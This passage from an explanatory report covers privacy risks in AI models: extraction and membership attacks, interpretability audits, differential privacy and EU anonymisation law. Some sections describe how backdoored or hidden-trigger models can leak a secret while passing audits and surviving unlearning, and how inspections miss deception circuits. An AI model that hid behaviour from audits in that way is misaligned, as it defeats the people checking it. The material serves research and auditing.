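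Small changes to an explanation do little to prevent copying. In an experiment by Yan, Hou and colleagues (2023), perturbing the explanations changed the accuracy of the copied model by less than one percentage point.

Differentially private training has a firmer basis because it limits each record's influence on the model, and that limit also covers any explanation that depends on the training data only through the model. Huang and colleagues report that this training substantially weakened their attacks while the models remained accurate. Ezzeddine and colleagues saw a larger drop in accuracy, from 96% to between 82% and 90%, depending on the strength of the protection.

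Their membership attack also remained effective when it could use counterfactuals. At one of the stronger privacy settings, it was right 27% of the time without them and 79% with them. This is probably because the bank's equivalent of a counterfactual generator worked directly from the training records, so the mathematical limit on the model did not apply to it. A company would have to protect the generator as well to close this gap. Neither kind of protection would stop someone from copying the model or working out Hanneke's income from her letter.

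Limits on access can help against attacks that use explanations. A cap on queries makes copying the model slower, although some attacks need few queries and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. For explanations that a company has already produced, the usual precautions for personal data apply, such as encryption, restricted access and deletion after a fixed time. However, these precautions also mean that fewer people can check the model's decisions.

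### How far this applies to language models

The 25 studies used images, tables, graphs and sensor data. Oksuz and colleagues say text and language models are sparsely covered, so most of what follows is inference.

Model copying is probably the smallest concern. Gradients reduced the number of queries needed to copy an image classifier by less when the classifier was deeper, and even the deeper classifiers are tiny next to a current language model. If a company has published its model's weights, an attacker already has the model and can calculate any explanation that depends only on the model and a chosen input, so publishing such an explanation leaks nothing more.

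The variance attack depends on overfitting, and large language models see much of their training text only once. Membership probes on their activations also performed poorly once researchers controlled for differences between the texts. An address that appears 30 times, like Hanneke's, might leave a clearer sign in an explanation, but the classifier results can't show whether it would.

The findings on influence scores are the ones that carry over most directly to language models, because showing someone a training document reveals its contents whatever kind of model was trained on it. Searching for the source of an output does no additional harm if the training text is already public. If a company offered the same search over private text, a question about a choir could return an old members' list with everyone's address.

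### Recovering a prompt from activations

A language model's activations can also expose the text someone types into it. Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position comes from a fixed table with one entry per token, so anyone with the weights can look up the token. Later layers also draw on other positions, but only earlier ones.

In principle, an attacker with the weights and exact activations could guess a message one token at a time and check each guess against the activations. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a message of 20 tokens would take at most 2 million guesses, compared with 100,000²⁰ for guessing it all at once. This assumes that different tokens produce distinguishable activations. Rounding or noise would make the attack harder.

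An experiment on image models suggests that sharing only a few active features might not reduce the risk. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, studied a classifier that runs partly on a user's device and partly on a server. The device sends only the strongest 5% of its activations. The researchers trained a second network to reconstruct the image from these activations, and scored each reconstruction's similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

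| What the server receives | Similarity of the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| All activations | 0.559 |
| The strongest 5%, with positions and values | 0.435 |
| Only the positions of the strongest 5% | 0.428 |
| Their values at random positions | 0.145 |
| Random positions | 0.142 |

An attacker who knew only which activations were strongest did almost as well as one who also knew their values. With photographs of faces, the attacker could identify people from the positions alone far more often than by chance.

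The result may not transfer fully to text. Positions in an image model partly correspond to places in the image, and shuffling them in small blocks reduced the similarity to 0.295. A sparse autoencoder's features have no such layout, but each ideally has a recognisable meaning, so a list of the features active at every token could still reveal a lot about a message. Goodfire's probes for Rakuten, for example, can use such features to tell which tokens belong to a phone number, though this doesn't show that anyone could recover the digits.

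If the company behind Hanneke's mail assistant keeps a record of active features for debugging, it should protect that record as carefully as her messages. The record might still contain much of the messages' content after the company deletes them.

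## What an inspection can prove about privacy and security

Suppose a company edits Hanneke's address out of its model and tells her that nothing of it remains. As evidence, it reports that thousands of prompts did not make the model output the address and that an inspection of the model's activations found no trace of it. The claim that nothing remains is the fourth claim about privacy and the hardest to support, because the company has to show that something is absent.

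### Finding something and finding nothing

One prompt that brings out Hanneke's nickname and four digits is enough to show that the model has memorised them, but a failure proves much less. If n independent attempts with the same kind of prompt all fail, the company can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 failures the limit is 0.3%, and at that rate someone who made 10,000 attempts would still see the address about 30 times. Because the company knows the address, it can avoid this uncertainty by calculating the address's probability directly. But both results hold only for the prompts it tried, and longer prompts can bring out much more, as they did with *Beloved*.

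Inspecting a model's internals has a similar limit. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70%. A team that checks only the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour can also miss features with harmless labels that contribute to that behaviour. In Hanneke's case, a feature labelled "concert listings" might carry part of her address.

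One recommendation is that inspectors report exactly what they covered, such as "no deception circuit among the top 10% of connections by attribution score" instead of "no deception circuit". The same caution applies to backdoor scans, since Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 models that had been backdoored to give a simple fixed reply.

Even a detailed analysis of a small network can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Researchers published an explanation of how these networks work in 2023. Another team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third team showed in 2025 that neither was complete.

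### When an explanation matches the model

An inspection can also go wrong because the explanation does not match the model. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the output. For methods that assign importance scores to parts of a model, Barez and colleagues suggest comparing each score with the measured effect of changing that part:

error = average of |assigned importance − measured effect|

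Suppose a method gives an attention head importance scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on three prompts, and switching the head off lowers the probability of the answer by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The scores differ from the measured drops by 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so the average error is about 0.17. The score for the first prompt is much too high.

A faithful explanation can still be incomplete. A method might measure one attention head's contribution accurately but miss ten others that contribute to the same answer. Barez and colleagues therefore treat completeness as a separate requirement, along with stability, causal validity and usefulness to people.

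Faithfulness is a particular concern with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, because the inspector reads the features of a second network that approximates the model. The two networks can produce the same output by different computations, so the model may have memorised Hanneke's address even if the second network has no feature for it.

### Certifying an interpretation

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how well such stand-ins, which they call interpretable replacement networks, hold up when someone rewords a sentence. In their example, an auditor reads the features active on a request about cultivating a pathogen and blocks the request. After a small rewording, the strongest features describe workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

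The score measures the overlap between the 20 strongest features before rewording and the 20 strongest after it. It is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one set. Two sets of 20 that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows averages over each model's layers.

| Model and replacement network | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
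|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2, rephrasing the sentence left an overlap of 0.05, or about two of the 20 features. A single synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next token in 21% of cases, so some of the changes in features may correctly reflect changes in the model rather than errors in the replacement network.

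These tests show that an interpretation can fail, but they can't rule out wordings that would make it fail worse. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated a mathematical guarantee. They call a replacement network faithful at a layer if

largest difference between its output and the model's ≤ t, for every activation in a region H

where t is a small tolerance. For a sparse autoencoder, the model's output here is the activation that the autoencoder tries to copy. For a transcoder, it is the output of the feed-forward block.

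To build the region H, the researchers collected the activations that reworded versions of a sentence produce at that layer, and included every point between them. A verification program then calculated a range that is certain to contain all the differences in the region. It can do this without trying each point. For example, if a number lies between 1 and 2, three times that number must lie between 3 and 6. Because the calculated range can be too wide, the researchers also searched for activations with the largest difference they could find. If the search finds a difference of 0.6 and the program rules out anything above 0.9, the true maximum lies between the two.

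GPT-2 had a substantial gap at every layer, and the gap grew in later layers. Direct search also found larger differences in later layers, so the verification program's conservative bounds do not explain the increase. At layer 1, the program proved an upper bound of just under 1 on the sparse autoencoder's error, but rewording the text changed the model's own activations by about as much.

The researchers retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with a method that penalises the calculated range, which reduced the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. But they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain among the strongest after rewording.

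An auditor would need guarantees of both a small error and stable features. A replacement network that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but useless. Ladner and Althoff do not say how small the error has to be, so someone would have to set the limit for each use.

The certificate also applies to only one layer at a time, and only to activations in the chosen region, which represents variations on a particular sentence. To join the layers, the researchers would have to prove that everything leaving one layer's region enters the next layer's region. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the regions they can handle are still about five times too small for this. A certified network also can't show Hanneke's address if its dictionary has no feature for that address, however closely the network copies the rest of the activations.

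Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious about the whole field. They describe the assumption that understanding a model's internals makes it safer as largely untested, and mention one study in which current tools for inspecting internals gave automated auditing agents no clear advantage. They advise using these methods as one layer of defence among several, not as a guarantee.

### A guarantee that needs no inspection

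Differential privacy limits in advance how much one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in the training. In the usual method, the training program caps the length of each record's gradient, sums the gradients and adds random noise. The amount of noise determines ε and δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ should be very small because it limits the probability that the main guarantee fails.

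Suppose one training record contains a customer number of nine random digits. A model trained without the record would output the right number with a probability of one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the model trained with the record outputs it with a probability of at most

2,981 × 10⁻⁹ + δ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ + δ

Nobody has to find the number in the weights or show that it isn't there. δ matters as much as ε here. If δ were 10⁻⁵, it would account for most of the limit.

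Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that this kind of limit also holds for an attacker who sends any number of prompts, provided they end up with a fixed number of candidates. With 100 candidates for the customer number, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, plus δ. They also constructed procedures that reach the limit, which proves that no stricter limit could hold in general.

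### What differential privacy does not cover

The guarantee weakens quickly when the same data appears in several records, because with k copies the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). The table shows the limit for the nine-digit customer number, ignoring δ.

| Records containing the number | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a billion | 3 in a million |
| 2 | 7 in a billion | 0.9% |
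| 3 | 20 in a billion | Practically none |
| 10 | 22 in a million | Practically none |
| 30 | Practically none | Practically none |

The other term, δ, also grows: at ε = 8, a second copy multiplies it by almost 3,000. Hanneke's address appears in 30 documents, so if each document counts as one record, the guarantee is almost meaningless for her. A company could count all the documents that mention her as a single record, but it would have to identify them before training.

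In practice, differential privacy can protect data much better than it guarantees. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m with differential privacy at values of ε up to 16 and with up to eight copies of a planted secret. They could not extract any of the secrets and found no measurable memorisation. Without differential privacy, the memorisation score, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight. This is encouraging for someone like Hanneke, but a test result does not guarantee protection.

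A secret that is easy to guess gets little protection. In another experiment, Che and colleagues released noisy counts of a set of texts with a privacy guarantee of ε = 1. An attacker with four guesses recovered one secret 41% of the time. The guarantee still held, because guessing the four most likely candidates without the counts would have found this secret 35.5% of the time. The attacker recovered a secret with 1,024 equally likely values only about 1% of the time.

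They turned this into a rule for how unpredictable a secret must be. For an attacker with m guesses, the probability of extraction stays below τ (for any τ up to 0.5, and again leaving δ aside) if the secret has at least this many bits:

required bits = 1.44 × k × ε + log₂(m / τ)

At ε = 8, a secret that appears once must have about 18 bits to keep the chance of guessing it in a single try within 1%. In the earlier example, Hanneke's address had a probability of one in 100 million without her notices, or about 27 bits, so it would meet this requirement if it appeared only once. With 30 copies, it would need 353 bits.

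The rule also helps an auditor decide which secrets to plant in a test. Che and colleagues applied it to a version of Pythia-410m trained with ε = 4, where the threshold was 9.09 bits. Guessing without the model reproduced 32.1% of the planted secrets below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. Extracting a secret below the threshold would therefore have been poor evidence that the model had memorised it.

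Differential privacy also generally involves meaningful trade-offs in performance, as Stout (2026) notes in *LLMs Are Not Databases*. For example, it made the image classifiers in the *DeepLeak* experiments worse. The method cannot distinguish a private address from a public fact in the same record, so it limits what the model learns about both.

Differential privacy also gives little protection against backdoors. Its guarantee weakens as the number of records it must cover grows, and it is practically meaningless for the hundreds of poisoned examples an attacker might add. An attacker who controls the training can also leave out the noise that the guarantee depends on.

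### Memorised text that nobody can extract

At ε = 8, differential privacy sets a strict limit on extracting the customer number but hardly any limit on signs that the model has memorised it. Che and colleagues measured such signs with any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of the correct token, and compared the average score with and without the record. Leaving δ aside again, the largest possible difference is

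tanh(ε / 2)

which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.999 at ε = 8. So a membership test might work almost perfectly on a model that gives away the customer number at most three times in a million.

Even without differential privacy, a secret's memorisation score can also rise while the secret remains hard to guess. Suppose the vocabulary has 16 tokens and the secret is four tokens long. A model that has never seen the secret gives each correct token a probability of 1/16. After training, it gives the correct token and three wrong ones a probability of 1/4 each. The memorisation score for the secret has risen by 1/4 − 1/16, or about 0.19. But four choices at each of four positions make 4⁴ = 256 equally likely sequences, so someone with 16 guesses has a 6.25% chance of including the right one, even if they can inspect every weight.

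Che and colleagues trained a small model on data built in this way. Its score rose by 0.187, and the true sequence ranked 26th of the 256. In a similar test on Pythia-410m, a loss-based test detected the secrets perfectly, but the right secret appeared in a list of 16 candidates in only one of 16 cases. The researchers don't know whether ordinary training ever produces this pattern. If it does, a membership test that detects Hanneke's concert notices could flag an address that no stranger could extract.

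### Extractable text that an audit misses

More worryingly, an audit can also miss a real leak. Che and colleagues proved that a model can output a secret every time it is given a particular unrelated input, while predicting the document that contains the secret exactly as if it had never been trained on it. An audit that measures the loss on that document, or prompts the model with its opening words, finds nothing.

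To build such a model, someone must control how it is trained or run. Che and colleagues exclude from their analysis anyone who can only add documents to someone else's training data. Their result therefore matters most when an auditor has reason to distrust the company, and less in Hanneke's ordinary case.

Fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B produced a close approximation. The special input brought out the secret at least 98% of the time, while the beginning of the document containing the secret never did. Membership tests worked better on longer secrets. When 5% of other texts were wrongly flagged, the best standard test found 8% to 23% of secrets of one or two tokens and 94% to 98% of those with 16 tokens. An attack that trains comparison models found all the secrets.

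Even that attack did no better than chance on another version, in which the secret was in the software around an unchanged model. An inspector who examined only the weights would also have found nothing, because the secret was not in them.

The researchers also tested what happens after a deletion request. They planted one copy of a secret in an ordinary document and another behind the special input, then ran unlearning until neither appeared in a check for word-for-word output. Afterwards, the copy in the ordinary document came out in 2 to 12% of attempts, but the copy behind the special input still came out in 81 to 100%, depending on the model and the unlearning method.

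Comparing a model's weights with those of a trusted earlier version might reveal such a change. Khilar detected changes in small backdoored models this way, but Che and colleagues did not try it. They also show a limit on what inspecting any single model can reveal. Two training procedures can release identical models even if, without Hanneke's record, one would have released the same model and the other a different one. Nobody can tell from the model which procedure produced it, so finding out whether her record made a difference requires knowing what the training would have produced without it.

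### When the law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. A company whose model counts as anonymous therefore has no GDPR duties for what the model contains, though it still has duties for personal data that people enter into the model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. In December 2024, at the request of the Irish authority, it set out how authorities should judge such a claim. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information from the training text may remain "absorbed" in its weights. A company has to show that two things are very unlikely for every person whose data it used:

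- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that the model would give out the data in response to queries, whether or not anyone was trying to obtain it.

The authority has to consider all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The probability must be "insignificant", though not necessarily zero. The opinion gives no figure, so a regulator would have to decide whether three in a million is low enough.

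A low average extraction rate is not enough, because the test applies to every person. A company also can't rely only on an output filter, since the EDPB notes that such measures may do nothing against direct extraction. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use.

The EDPB also states that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered. It asks authorities to check who tested the model, how and with what results, and whether the company used effective techniques such as differential privacy. If an authority cannot confirm that the company took effective measures, it can conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. In practice, the company has to support its claim that the model no longer contains Hanneke's address, without her having to prove otherwise.

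### Newer guidance

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) is a draft that applies to data in general and mentions AI models specifically. It was open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft takes account of the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, which is dated 4 September 2025 in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

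That case matters for language models, although it was not about them, because the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. A customer who uses a model through a filtered website may have no realistic way to obtain Hanneke's address, but the company that holds the weights and the training text does. If the company is likely to pass the weights to someone who might be able to extract the address, the draft would treat the address as personal data for the company as well.

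Under the draft, an inference also counts against anonymity if it concerns an identifiable person, could affect their rights or interests, relies on the data under examination and could not come from general knowledge. If a model outputs jan.devries@koorutrecht.nl for Jan de Vries of Koor Utrecht, it may only be applying a common pattern, whereas no pattern would produce Hanneke's nickname and four digits.

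The EDPB accepts several ways of showing whether an inference relies on someone's data. Ideally, the investigator traces how the inference came about. If the process is too opaque, they can compare two versions, one made with the person's records and one without. If the inference works only with the records, it depends on them. When neither method is possible, the inference is presumed not to have relied on the person's data if there is evidence that general knowledge would have been enough, but others can challenge that presumption.

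Membership alone can also reveal something about a person. In the draft's example, someone works out from supposedly anonymous data that Alex is in a rowing club. But an attack that gets one employee's salary right is not effective if nobody can tell which employee it is. By similar reasoning, a secret hidden among 256 equally likely candidates might count as anonymous in some settings, but it probably shouldn't if an attacker can easily try them all.

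These rules could change. Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026) reports that EU institutions were negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a set of reforms that could alter core concepts of the GDPR.

### The view that weights are not a database

Some lawyers think regulators should pay less attention to a model's weights. Writing for the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout argues that a model contains probabilities learned from text, not a table of records. Word-for-word memorisation is rare and mostly affects repeated material, and developers can reduce it further by removing duplicates and filtering. On this view, a privacy violation occurs when a model discloses someone's information, and the law should regulate that disclosure. Stout also argues that strict rules for the weights would hold back useful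 technology to prevent a small harm.

Stout is right that a correct-looking address does not prove that a model memorised it. Models invent some personal details and guess others, as Luo and colleagues found with email addresses.

The argument that relies on memorisation being rare is weaker. Stout says the first extraction study, by Carlini and colleagues, found 604 memorised texts among more than 600,000 that GPT-2 generated, a rate of about 0.1%. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of these, so 0.1% is a minimum. Stout also cites rates of 1 to 4% for recent large models, but acknowledges that such tests use ordinary text and don't directly measure how easily someone could obtain sensitive personal data.

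The EDPB's opinion acknowledges that models, unlike databases, usually contain no records that someone could isolate. It still applies data protection law because information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The EDPB and Stout disagree about when the law should apply. Under the EDPB's test, it applies if someone could realistically obtain Hanneke's address from the model. Stout, whose legal analysis mainly concerns American law, would usually wait until the model disclosed the address.

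### What internal evidence could add for a regulator

An inspection of a model's internals is most useful to a regulator when it finds something. Patil and colleagues read deleted facts from intermediate layers, and a test of final answers could have missed them. The EDPB's definition of extraction includes deducing personal data from the model itself with little or no use of prompts. If an inspector can recover Hanneke's address from the activations without knowing it beforehand, the company can't call the model anonymous just because its chatbot withholds the address. The finding would matter most if the weights were public, because strangers could then recover the address too.

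Explanation methods might also help to trace an inference, which the draft guidelines prefer. Suppose a model completes an address correctly, and the company says the model guessed it. An inspector could use activation patching to replace the name or employer with another. The company's account becomes more plausible if the address changes to match, and less plausible if the digits stay the same whatever the prompt contains.

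The regulator would need evidence that the trace is faithful. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of the chosen parts with that of random parts of the same size, repeating the analysis with other random starts and settings, and testing reworded prompts. They also recommend reporting the cases the explanation doesn't cover. Most of the neuron and feature edits described earlier lack the comparison with random parts.

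Comparing the model with one trained without the person's records would be more reliable than a trace. The comparison measures what her documents changed in the model, and it doesn't require knowing which weights store the address, which only a testbed such as LACUNA records. For a large model, this could mean repeating an expensive training run for a single complaint. A company could compare smaller models instead, but the result might not hold for the large one, because models of different sizes memorise different texts.

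An inspection that finds nothing adds little to a failed extraction test unless the inspector can state how much of the model the inspection covered and how often the method detects data known to be there. A company could measure the detection rate by planting invented addresses in a copy of the model, some of them 30 times, and having an inspector look for them without a list. If the inspector found 90 of 100, the regulator would know that the method misses about one planted address in ten. The rate for Hanneke's address could differ because the model learned it from varied concert notices during its original training.
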